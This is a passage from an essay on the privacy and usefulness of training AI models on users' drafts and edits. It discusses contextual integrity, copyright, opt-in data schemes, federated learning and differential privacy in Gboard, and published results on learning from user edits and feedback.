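The result depends heavily on step 5. A supporter of training could say that the relevant context is the use of online software, whose makers routinely study what users do. Kumar and colleagues recommend defining a context by its social domain, such as education, rather than by its platform or business model. That fits Ruth, who would say she was writing to her manager. But the colleague who reads a draft is only an analogy, and Nissenbaum acknowledges that many new practices have no clear precedent. She also accepts that established norms may reflect the interests of the powerful.

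A deeper problem is that Nissenbaum's theory could miss the step critics object to. The company already had Ruth's sentence, because the assistant needed it to make a suggestion, and training need not send it to anyone new. Training changes how the company uses the sentence, but use is not one of Nissenbaum's five parameters. Training on drafts is a good reason to add it. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged her to do so, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded.

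Nissenbaum also warns that mouse clicks and similar signals fall outside privacy norms because they seem meaningless on their own. Her test therefore works better for a deleted sentence than for the cursor movements in an interaction trace.

### What companies can answer

Companies can reply that a model learns patterns and publishes nothing. Ruth's sentence and many others give the model a better general grasp of how people write to their managers, but her own manager learns nothing about her. This is a strong reply to critics who rely on Warren and Brandeis or on Ford's memoirs. Even the ban on describing the royal etchings does not support their case, because a pattern from thousands of drafts does not describe any one draft.

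The reply assumes that the model cannot repeat Ruth's sentence, but models sometimes memorize passages from their training data. It also doesn't answer Nissenbaum's objection, which is about whether the company should have used the sentence at all.

Copyright gives critics only limited support. It governs copying but does not give authors control over every use of their work. The Supreme Court emphasised in Ford's case that nobody can own facts or ideas, so a model may learn from Ruth's email that people asking for fewer late shifts often explain why. But training requires copying the text, so a company needs either the author's permission or an exception such as fair use.

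The Court treated a work's unpublished status as a key factor against fair use, though not always a decisive one. In 1992 Congress amended the statute to make clear that unpublished status does not by itself rule out fair use. The Court also called harm to the market the most important factor. Ford's publishers lost a sale, but there is no market for Ruth's email. A novelist whose unpublished chapters helped a model produce competing books would have a better case. Copyright is therefore more useful to professional writers than to people whose drafts are merely private.

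Another reply is that most drafts are trivial. People's autosaved files are full of shopping lists and apologies for late replies, and few are at a "crucial" stage of anything. Warren and Brandeis would answer that the value of a text is irrelevant, but they were defending a right to stop publication, and other people lose very little when a shopping list goes unpublished. A ban on training could deprive every user of a better product, so it is fair to ask how much the drafts matter to their writers.

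It is hard to tell which drafts are trivial. Ruth's threat is eight words long, in a routine email. A filter designed to catch diagnoses and passwords would probably miss it.

The strongest objection to a blanket ban is that it would also forbid harmless training. Autocorrect, for example, could not be trained on users' corrections of "teh" to "the". Someone who fixes a typo has not decided to withhold anything, so the argument from deletion does not apply. Critics would do better to defend a narrower rule that lets companies train on spelling corrections but not on content the writer removed.

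Even this rule would be hard to apply, because a record of edits does not include the reasons for them. If Ruth changes "my illness" to "personal reasons", software might record the change as an improvement in style when she made it to hide a fact. A cautious company could train only on changes of a letter or two, but it would lose most of what a model could learn from edits.

### If nothing ever leaked

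If a company could guarantee that its model would never reproduce any part of a draft and that no employee would ever read one, objections based on publication would be much weaker, but the objection about confidence would remain. Ruth shared her words to get help with an email, and the company used them, including a sentence she had decided to leave out, to improve its product.

Even under such a guarantee, the company would have used Ruth's words without asking, which is a real objection but a much weaker one than the objection to exposing her. A friend who secretly reads your diary wrongs you even if they never tell anyone, but that friend then knows your secrets, whereas the training would leave nobody knowing anything about Ruth.

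A chilling effect could also remain, because writers who distrusted the guarantee would still hold back, however well it worked. The effect should shrink if people came to trust it.

Neither objection justifies a total ban on training on drafts. Critics want to protect the writer's decision about whether to release a draft, and a writer who agrees to share drafts with a company has made that decision, although any people named in them have not agreed. If models don't leak drafts, the case against training on unfinished work supports asking writers for permission first, especially before using words they deleted.

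## The case for volunteers and for learning without collecting the text

A company that accepts these objections can ask people before it trains on their drafts, and it can design the training so that nobody at the company can read them. Supporters of a middle position agree that edits and interaction traces are worth learning from, but they want at least one of these safeguards, and ideally both, because each addresses a different complaint. If Ruth volunteers her drafts, the company has her permission, but an employee may still read them. Her phone can prevent that by hiding the text, but the company could still train on it without asking her. Most existing schemes provide only one of the safeguards.

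### Opt-in schemes in code editors

The code editor Zed has a model called Zeta that predicts a programmer's next edit. Zed trained the first version on about 500 hand-picked examples. Zed's *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up* reports that the second version was trained on nearly 100,000 examples from people who had opted in, and that its suggestions had a 30% better acceptance rate. Zed had also started giving the model definitions from other files, so the improvement can't be credited to the volunteers' data alone. The company admits that the new model may still fall short of some larger ones. Even so, Zed was able to build a better default model with a collection far smaller than Cursor's daily traffic.

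Zed accepts training data only from projects with permissive open-source licences. It may collect the code around the cursor, recent edits, the model's prediction, error reports, and the project's address and version. As with Copilot, the code and edits can include lines that the programmer deletes before committing, so volunteers are still sharing drafts. Zed removes access tokens and email addresses before training.

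Zed published the small dataset behind its first model but is keeping the larger one private, because users "opted into collection and training, not into public data sharing". That is a careful reading of what people agreed to. But in its documentation, Zed still describes the training dataset as publicly available, so a cautious volunteer would have to ask which statement applies.

When a programmer works under an organisation's licence, JetBrains requires consent from both the programmer and an administrator, so no single employee can give away the firm's code. The company tried the idea on its own staff first and calls the results promising, though it gives no figures. It promises that users can withdraw consent "with immediate effect", but withdrawal stops only new collection.

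Zed's rule keeps most confidential code out of its training data, but JetBrains most wants confidential professional code. An opt-in works best for code that its author was going to publish anyway.

### Conversations in return for a free chatbot

A project can sometimes attract many volunteers. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two free chatbots, based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from April 2023 to May 2024. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept an agreement about collecting, using and sharing their conversations, and then confirm a second time. The researchers gathered over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

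WildChat's offer of free access probably affected who used it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that free access without a login may have attracted people with low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to push the model into producing explicit content. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They found that expert "power" users were heavily overrepresented in WildChat and that many of its prompts looked automated. By the end of the periods they studied, 55.3% of WildChat tasks involved generating text, compared with 11.6% of Copilot tasks.

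This bias isn't necessarily harmful. A company building an email assistant might welcome a collection with so much writing in it, though a model trained on experts' prompts may respond poorly to a vague request from somebody like Ruth. Hicke and Tomlinson could measure the bias only because Microsoft had records of people who had not volunteered. A company could use the same comparison to correct its sample without training on the non-volunteers' records.

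A conversation can also cause harm even if the user agreed to share it. WildChat's developers used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, but *Trust No Bot* (2024) still found "deeply personal self-disclosures" in the dataset. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) linked conversations that seemed to come from one person using several internet addresses. The maintainers have since removed some users' data at their request, but they cannot recall copies already downloaded.

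Volunteers can provide edits as well as conversations. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who installed a tool that logs their work with coding agents and publishes the logs. The data shows which lines the agent wrote and which the programmer kept. Programmers deleted about 30% of the agents' code before committing. Baumann and colleagues warn that these early adopters may not resemble other programmers. The programmers agreed to publish their logs, which is not quite the same as agreeing to let anyone train a model on them.

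### A model that learns from one person

An assistant on Ruth's laptop could learn from her edits and store what it learns only there. If she regularly deletes grovelling endings, it could save a note about this and write plainer endings for her, without changing any other user's model.

Jin and colleagues built something similar, although not on people's own devices. They had a model summarise each person's past conversations in a short profile, then trained a shared model to use these profiles. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 59.8% preferred expert-level answers and 24.1% preferred answers a beginner could follow. Half wanted fuller answers and 36% wanted concise ones. A model with one style will disappoint many people, so there is a good case for personal adaptation even apart from privacy.

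But a new user starts with an empty profile, and nobody benefits from anyone else's corrections. If the assistant runs on a company's servers, the profile has to go there with each request, so the company still processes it. A private model can also embarrass its owner. An assistant that had learned Ruth's diagnosis might suggest it in a message to a colleague.

### How Gboard learns from typing

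*Federated learning* lets many people improve a shared model while their text stays on their devices. The longest-running large system of this kind is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which uses small language models to predict words and correct mistakes. Google first tested federated learning there in 2017, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, explain the method, which works roughly like this:

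1. Google's server sends the current model to phones that are charging and have an unmetered internet connection. A typical round needs at least 6,500 of them.
2. Each phone trains its copy on what its owner has typed. It then subtracts the old model's numbers from the new ones, and the difference is its *update*.
3. If the update is larger than a fixed limit, the phone shrinks it to that limit. This is called *clipping*.
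4. The phones send their updates, and the server adds them together.
5. The server adds random noise to the total, divides by the number of phones, and changes the shared model accordingly.
6. The server repeats this for thousands of rounds. A phone that has taken part has to wait, often for several days, before it can do so again.

Google never receives the typed text, but an update can still reveal some of it. Gboard's models store 96 numbers for each word in their vocabulary, and training on a sentence changes these numbers only for the words in that sentence. Suppose Ruth types the line from her clinic letter on her phone. If the name of her diagnosis is in the model's vocabulary, anyone who can inspect her update could see that she used it.

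*Secure aggregation* hides individual updates from the server. Ruth's phone and a stranger's phone might share a secret random number, say 58. Ruth's phone adds 58 to one number in its update, and the stranger's phone subtracts 58 from the corresponding number in its own. The server receives two numbers that are meaningless individually, but the 58s cancel when it adds them, so the sum is correct. Real systems do this for every number in the update and across many phones. In 2023 only two of Google's more than twenty privately trained Gboard models used secure aggregation, so the server could read individual updates for the others.

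Even a correct sum can give somebody away. If Ruth were the only one of 6,500 people to type a rare word, the total would show that somebody had typed it. Clipping and noise deal with this. Leaving out some refinements, the server computes

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\eta}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Delta_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right),$$

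where $\theta$ stands for the model's numbers, $\Delta_i$ for the update from phone $i$, $m$ for the number of phones, $C$ for the clipping limit and $\eta$ for the size of the step. In a training run for British English, Xu and colleagues set $C$ to 5 and the noise to seven times that. Any single phone's contribution disappears in noise of that size. A habit that thousands of phones share does not, because their updates add up.

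### What differential privacy guarantees

*Differential privacy* makes this protection exact. Take two sets of training data, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except for one unit, such as one email. A training method $M$ satisfies the definition if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Adding or removing the unit can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy but requires more noise, as *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and no allowance, the factor is at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1, so somebody who studied the finished model would learn almost nothing about whether that email was in the training data.

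The privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one unit. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) reports that most tests on language models have used a single text record. With that unit, people who contribute more records get less protection. This is a serious problem for drafts, because one email can produce dozens of records.

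### Forty versions of one email

Suppose autosave stores 40 versions of Ruth's email, and a company trains on all of them with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each record. To find out how well Ruth is protected, remove the versions one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to $e^{0.1}$, so removing all 40 can change it by up to

$$\left(e^{0.1}\right)^{40} = e^{4} \approx 55.$$

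The bound for Ruth is therefore $\varepsilon = 4$, although the company can truthfully advertise 0.1. Someone might initially think there is a 50% chance that Ruth's drafts were in the training data. If she had contributed one record, studying the model could raise that estimate to at most 52.5%. With 40 records, it could rise to 98%. Any allowance $\delta$ also grows, here by a factor of about 510.

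The ratio of 55 is a limit on what could leak, and the actual leak may be far smaller. But that is a poor assumption here, because 40 nearly identical drafts that all mention a diagnosis push the model in the same direction. The company could keep only the last version, but it would lose the edits it wanted to learn from.

### Protecting the person, and what it costs

The remedy is to count everything one person contributed as a single unit. Gboard's method almost does this automatically. If Ruth typed all 40 versions on her phone, they would go into the same update in a given round, and clipping would limit that update's effect on the model however much she had typed. The unit is a device, though, so somebody who also types on a tablet gets weaker protection.

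Companies that train on their own servers need another method. A company could bring Ruth's total back to 0.1 by giving each of her 40 records an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0025, but this would take roughly 40 times as much noise. In *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, Ganesh and Charles (2025) first cap the number of examples from each user. They then either add enough noise to cover everything a user may contribute, or build each training batch from randomly chosen users instead of randomly chosen examples. Choosing users worked better in most of their tests.

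A low cap reduces the noise but throws data away. Ganesh and Charles found that the median number of examples per user made a good cap when they trained on randomly chosen examples. If the median user had saved three versions, the company would discard 37 of Ruth's 40.

Both methods improved a model with 350 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) over the untuned version. So private data can be useful even when each person is protected. But Ganesh and Charles note that the extra noise does more damage as models get larger.

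Other recent results show how much performance can be lost, even with weaker protection. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model trained from scratch with differential privacy. It performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, according to Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*. Its guarantee covers single sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than all of one person's data. Fine-tuning an existing model with differential privacy is easier, but Wu (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, describes the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning as "substantial", particularly for large models. The leading assistants are far larger than VaultGemma, so a company that protected each user's drafts with differential privacy might lose much of the benefit of training on them.

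### Gboard's typing data now leaves the phone

Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that by July 2025 Google was using federated learning with differential privacy for every production Gboard language model it trained on user data. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) describe the purpose of the method in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* as keeping raw data, including what people type, on users' devices.

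Google has since changed this. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system in which phones upload the training data itself, in encrypted form. The server decrypts it only inside *trusted execution environments*, sealed areas of a processor designed so that even the server's operator cannot see inside. Before uploading, a phone checks a public log of the programs allowed to process the data. The system releases the decryption keys only to those programs, and the keys expire after a set time. Google's engineers receive the trained model, with noise already added, but not what users typed.

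The new system is faster, and outsiders can inspect the programs that run on the server, which was impossible before. For a Japanese model, the old method used data from 8.5 million phones over 38 days, while the new one gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days. Google trained an English model in three weeks instead of two months. In a live test, people typed about as fast with it as with the old model and changed its suggestions about as often.

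In exchange, users have to trust the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known weaknesses. They still call the system federated learning, using a 2024 definition based on who controls the data. It doesn't meet the older definition, which was based on where the training happens. The new system is probably an improvement for users who mainly worry that a Google employee might read their typing, but those who want their typing to stay on their phones, as they were promised, have lost that protection.

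The English model also has a stronger privacy guarantee than its predecessor. Daly and colleagues measure privacy loss with a quantity called zCDP, written $\rho$, which fell from 0.641 to 0.215. A standard formula converts this into the more familiar measure:

$$\varepsilon \le \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

If $\delta$ is one in ten billion, $\varepsilon$ falls from about 8.3 to about 4.7. Even this improved guarantee for each device is slightly weaker than the $\varepsilon = 4$ that Ruth got from a method that protected only single records. Anyone alarmed by a ratio of 55 would therefore need to know $\varepsilon$, as well as whether a company protects whole devices or people, before being reassured.

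Supporters can reply that these limits describe the worst case. When Sinha and McKenna gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data, they found no sign that it could reproduce the next 50. This is encouraging, but VaultGemma has a smaller $\varepsilon$ (at most 2), and they tested only for copied text.

### Reaching large models indirectly

Google has so far used its new system only for models of up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. To improve larger models, companies use private data to guide the production of *synthetic data*, which is text that a model generates.

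Google had a large model generate the kind of messages people type on phones, without showing it any user's text. Training Gboard's small models first on these messages instead of ordinary web text improved their next-word accuracy by 22.8%. Xu and Zhang report that private training on real typing was still critical before release. Google then used small, privately trained models to help judge which synthetic examples were most like real typing, and gave those examples more weight when training Gboard's larger proofreading model.

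Apple has a similar method for email, but asks users first. It generates synthetic emails on many topics and sends numerical summaries of them to some devices whose owners have opted in to sharing analytics. Each device compares these with a few recent emails and reports which synthetic email is closest. Noise in the reports keeps Apple from learning which email any one device reported, but Apple can see which are reported most often. If many people had written messages like Ruth's, Apple might learn to generate more emails about shift changes without receiving hers.

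These methods work well for learning what people write about, but less well for learning how they correct it. Apple's method would show that requests for fewer late shifts are common, but not how Ruth changed her closing line. Much of the value of an interaction trace is in details like that, which noise and averaging tend to remove.

### Where permission and protection come apart

The following table compares the schemes.

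| Scheme | Does the company or project ask first? | What leaves the device? | Formal limit on one contributor's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zed | Yes | Readable code and edits | None described |
| WildChat | Yes | Readable conversations, which the researchers publish | None described |
| Gboard's older system | No, but users can opt out | Updates based on typing | Per device |
| Gboard's new system | No, but users can opt out | Encrypted training data | Per device |
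| Apple's synthetic emails | Yes | A noisy choice between synthetic emails | Differential privacy |
| A profile kept on one device | Depends on the product | Nothing, if the assistant also runs there | Not needed, as no shared model learns from it |

Apple's method is the only one here that trains a shared model with users' permission and without ever receiving their text, but it also learns the least from each person.

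Differential privacy also gives weaker protection when many contributors share the same secret, as can happen in email, because it limits each contributor's influence separately. Suppose Ruth's manager sends 30 employees a confidential message about redundancies, and all of them quote it in their replies. If a company trains on the replies with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per person, the bound for the manager's message is 3, so including the message could make a given training result up to about 20 times as likely. The manager may never have used the product or agreed to anything. Sinha and McKenna give the same warning about VaultGemma, which can generally supply a fact that appears in many training sequences.

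Differential privacy also does not limit what a company collects. It restricts what someone can learn from the trained model, but the drafts may still sit on a server where employees can read them and hackers can steal them. It would not have protected the Grok Build user whose password database the tool uploaded, because that exposure did not depend on any model. Keeping the files on the user's computer would have prevented it.

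## Whether drafts and edits make models more helpful

Volunteer schemes and privacy techniques give a company less to learn from than everyone's readable drafts would. How much users lose as a result depends on how much drafts and interaction traces improve a model. They clearly help with one job, predicting a programmer's next change. GitHub and Zed both found finished code a poor substitute for records of people editing. For assistants that hold conversations, the gains are real but mostly modest, and they shrink when developers don't filter the data. Most of the published experiments used volunteers, employees or simulated users, so they give little support for including everybody's data by default.

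### Three ways to learn from one edit

Suppose an assistant drafts "Hi Sam, please find the report attached. Best regards" and the user changes it to "Hi Sam, report attached. Thanks". The product now has a record of the context $x$ (the user's request and any text the assistant gathered), the model's output $y$, and the edited version $y'$. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, by Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, analyses three ways to train on such records.

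A company can simply train the model to imitate the edited text. Over $n$ records, it looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\pi(y' \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the text $y'$ in the context $x$. From this record the model learns that "Hi Sam, report attached. Thanks" is a good email. It learns nothing about what was wrong with the original, because the original does not appear in the formula.

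Imitation fails when people fix only some of what bothers them. If the user had been in a hurry and changed only "Best regards", the model would learn to write emails that still say "please find the report attached". Misra and colleagues assume that each edit has a probability of at least $\gamma$ of producing the best possible text. Under their assumptions, the edited texts are at most $1 - \gamma$ times as far from the ideal as the model's originals. If $\gamma$ is 0.3, up to 70% of the gap can remain, however many edits the company collects.

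Preference training uses both versions, and treats the edit as evidence that $y'$ is better than $y$. For each record, the company tries to increase

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Both fractions start at 1, so $\sigma$ gives 0.5. With $\beta$ set to 1, if training doubles the probability of the edited email and halves that of the original, $\sigma$ rises to $2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8$. The model becomes more likely to write the short version and less likely to write the stiff one. This works even if the user only partly improved the email, because the edited version is still better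 than the original.

But the formula depends only on how the two probabilities compare. Training could also reach 0.8 by cutting the original email's probability to a quarter and leaving the edited one's alone. The freed probability would go to other texts, which might be worse than either email. Preference training therefore needs records that cover the range of what the model might write.

The remaining method uses only the amount of editing. The *edit distance* is the smallest number of words somebody has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Here the user deletes "please", "find", "the" and "regards", and replaces "Best" with "Thanks", so the cost is 5. The company trains a second model, $f$, to predict this cost for any text, and then uses reinforcement learning to minimise the average of

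$$f(x, y) + \beta \bigl(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr).$$

The second term discourages the model from moving far from where it started. A cost of 5 does not show which words annoyed the user, so the model has to infer them from many records. Misra and colleagues find that this approach needs the least data when costs follow a simple pattern and the logs already contain some good answers. If the logs lack good answers, the predicted costs may be badly wrong for the texts the company wants.

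Edit distance is also a crude measure of quality. Correcting a wrong date adds 1 to the distance, while replacing "Best regards" with "Thanks" adds 2, though the wrong date could do far more harm. If the user sends a bad email without reading it, the distance is zero.

Edit distance also can't distinguish a deletion made for quality from one made for privacy. Removing "because of my diagnosis" from Ruth's email gives an edit distance of 4, the same as removing "at your earliest convenience". A model trained on many such edits, by any of the three methods, could learn that mentioning one's health to explain a request is bad writing. It would then be less useful to people who want to give that explanation.

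### What happened with simulated editors

Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preference training on emails and summaries, but left out the cost method because it was too hard to implement. Another language model played the user, with a hidden list of preferences such as a professional greeting and closing. A "strong" user enforced every preference, while a "weak" user enforced a random selection each time. The researchers collected 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails from each kind of user.

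They then had the strong user edit 200 new texts for each task. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the model's text, so a lower number means less editing.

| Training method | Summaries, trained on strong user | Summaries, trained on weak user | Emails, trained on strong user | Emails, trained on weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
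| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and preference together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation cut the editing of summaries by 43% when the training edits were thorough, and by almost nothing when they were partial, as the theory predicts. Preference training on thorough edits made the summaries worse than they were without training. Models trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions before scoring. The combined method reduced editing of summaries by 78% in the best case but hardly helped with emails when the training edits were partial. Switching between models, and gradually favouring the one whose texts users edited least, avoided the worst results.

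So edits can teach a model a lot if the editor always wants the same things and says so clearly. Simulated users do this much more reliably than people. Li, Pan and colleagues compared the feedback in two collections of conversations in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026). They counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Simulated users gave such feedback in 97.0% of tasks and real users in 50.4%. The gap was nearly as large among similar tasks. Edits are a different kind of feedback, but a 78% reduction with a simulated editor is probably a poor guide to what a company would get from real editors.

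### Learning from the next message

A chatbot company can't see the edits that people make in other programs, but it does see what they write next. Kleine Buening and colleagues use that message to work out which parts of the previous answer to change:

1. Take an answer from a log, together with the user's next message.
2. Calculate the probability the model gives to each token of the answer, using only the conversation up to that point.
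3. Calculate the probabilities again after adding the user's next message to the prompt as a hint.
4. Make tokens more likely if the hint raised their probability, and less likely if the hint lowered it.

For the token $y_i$, and with $o$ standing for the next message, the size of the adjustment depends on

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

Suppose the assistant ends Ruth's email with "I would be eternally grateful", and she replies, "Less grovelling, please." If "eternally" has a probability of 0.20 without her reply and 0.05 with it, then $A_i = \log(0.05/0.20) \approx -1.39$, and training makes the word less likely. If "Thursday" has a probability of 0.60 both times, $A_i$ is zero and training doesn't adjust it. When the researchers followed an email draft with an unrelated arithmetic question, the values were close to zero for the whole draft,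 so a change of subject has little effect on training.

The researchers trained four small open models on the 14,000 WildChat conversations, which contain about 50,000 exchanges. These came from a selection that keeps about 3% of WildChat, mostly conversations with complaints or requests for changes. The table shows scores for two of the models, and for a version of the larger one trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations.

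| Test | 8-billion-parameter model: before | After selected conversations | After random conversations | 4-billion-parameter model: before | After selected conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (an AI judge compares answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
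| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Training on the selected conversations improved the larger model on every test. The smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on maths and coding, the only decline of more than 0.1 points among the four models. The other two models improved slightly or stayed the same. Training on random conversations gave smaller gains and a small loss on maths and coding, so selecting conversations accounted for nearly half of the AlpacaEval gain.

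How a company uses the conversations matters even more. The smaller model's AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 when the researchers trained it to imitate the assistant's answers in the selected conversations. Many of those answers came from older, weaker models, and the useful information was in the complaints that users often made about the answers.

These models are much smaller than today's leading assistants. Kleine Buening and colleagues think their method works best when a model is good at interpreting complaints, which favours large models. But a better model also makes fewer of the mistakes people complain about, so it isn't clear whether the gains would grow or shrink with larger models.

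### How much of the gain came from users

Jin and colleagues trained on conversations using a different method, which they call reinforcement learning from human interaction. When a user complained about an answer, the model rewrote it using the complaint as guidance. They then used preference training to favour the rewrite over the original. They also gave the model a short profile of each user's tastes.

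Unlike most other researchers, Jin and colleagues also trained another model in the same way, except that it answered the request from scratch, without seeing the complaint or its first answer. An AI judge compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, estimating how that user would rate them. Without either kind of training, the model won 32.5% of the time. Training on answers written from scratch raised this to 46.3%, and training on rewrites guided by complaints raised it to 52.0%. Users' complaints therefore account for less than a third of the improvement.

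On AlpacaEval, which isn't designed around any particular user, using the complaints made almost no difference. The untrained model scored 20.9, compared with 34.7 after training on answers from scratch and 35.2 after using the complaints. The from-scratch method still used real people's requests, so this result doesn't show that a company can do without conversations altogether. But a request usually reveals less than the whole record of how somebody reacted to the answer.

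In another version, the model wrote 64 answers to each request, and a *reward model* (a model trained to score answers) picked the best and worst. Giving the reward model a profile of the user raised the judge's rating for personal fit from 52.7% to 61.0%, while AlpacaEval scores rose from 77.0 to 77.9. Users' histories therefore helped the model suit each user much more than they improved its answers for everyone else.

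Ten people also compared answers and preferred the two trained models to the untrained one 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. That supports the training as a whole but does not show how much the complaints contributed. For maths, the researchers simulated users who pointed to the faulty step in a wrong solution without correcting it. Average scores on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8. Knowing where a mistake lies is clearly useful, but here that knowledge came from a dataset that people had marked up step by step, and real users may not spot the faulty step.

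### Is users' feedback too noisy?

People change their minds, complain about things they didn't ask for, and sometimes encourage a model to do something harmful. Jin and colleagues found that training on guided rewrites improved their two overall measures by 23.4 and 17.7 points with a quality filter, but by only 2.5 and 3.3 points without one. The filter used reward models, so part of the gain came from what those models had learned from other data.

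Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) reached a more pessimistic result in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They asked a stronger model to write better answers where users had complained, sometimes using the complaint and sometimes from scratch. Training on the answers that used the complaint helped with short questions written by researchers, but not with longer, more complex requests from real users. Feedback was also hard to detect. Their labeling model found only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

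Another possible explanation for the poor results is that the feedback was good but the judge was bad. In their comparison of the two kinds of improved answer on one set of conversations, a reward model preferred the answer that used the user's complaint only 19% of the time when it couldn't see the complaint, and 48% of the time when it could.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether user feedback helps models correct answers. They planted errors in good answers, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out a crucial condition, and asked models to improve them. A large model fixed 86.3% of the errors on its own and 95.6% when a simulated user explained how to fix them. A small model fixed 42.7% and 77.9%. Complaints from real conversations raised the large model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the small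 model's from 26% to 53%.

The researchers then looked at cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem. With real complaints and the large model, an AI judge picked the corrected answer 34% of the time, and otherwise preferred the uncorrected one or called a tie. Judges seemed to reward changes in style and to miss the same errors that the model had failed to fix without feedback. This is a good reason to distrust AI judges, including when their verdicts support training on user data. Kleine Buening and colleagues' largest reported gain, 8.2 points, is on a test that uses an AI judge.

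But Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't show that training on feedback works. They gave a model feedback about one answer and checked whether it improved that answer. Training has to make the model better at later requests from other people, and the researchers only expect their result to carry over. Their check on real conversations is also weak. It measured whether the new answer did what the user had requested, which favours a model that has seen the request, and human annotators agreed with it only slightly more often than they would by chance.

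A serious difficulty is that one person's feedback may not apply to everyone else. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model should not start giving everyone vegan recipes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to judge which complaints should affect future answers to everyone, and only 47.9% passed.

Li and colleagues divide feedback more finely. Suppose Ruth replies to a draft, "You left out the dates I gave you. I never say 'kind regards'. Will it rain tomorrow?" Omitting the dates would be an error in any answer to her request. The closing is her own preference, and the question about rain is unrelated to the draft. Li and colleagues train one part of their system to avoid such errors and another to decide when such a preference might suit a new request, and they discard the rest of the feedback. In real conversations, their model classed about 19%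 of the pieces of feedback as errors, 43% as preferences and 38% as unusable.

Li and colleagues used simulated feedback to compare this sorting with Kleine Buening's method of training on whole messages. Sorting the feedback raised one model's average score from 49.2 to 55.9 and another's from 49.8 to 53.2. Training on whole messages raised the first model's score only to 49.6 and lowered the second's to 48.7. The gains from 15,000 pieces of real feedback were smaller. The second model improved by 3.8 points at following instructions and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, but only by about 1 on new requests from the same collection of real conversations.

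Users' feedback is therefore usable for training, but a company that trains on all of it should expect little improvement, because much of it applies to only one person and belongs in that person's settings or profile.

### Why finished code was not enough for GitHub

The evidence that drafts make models more helpful is strongest for predicting a programmer's next edit, which is a different task from answering questions. GitHub launched "next edit suggestions" for Copilot in February 2025. If a programmer renames a function, for example, the feature can suggest the same change wherever the program uses that function. GitHub needed its own model because the large models were too slow and the small ones made poor suggestions.

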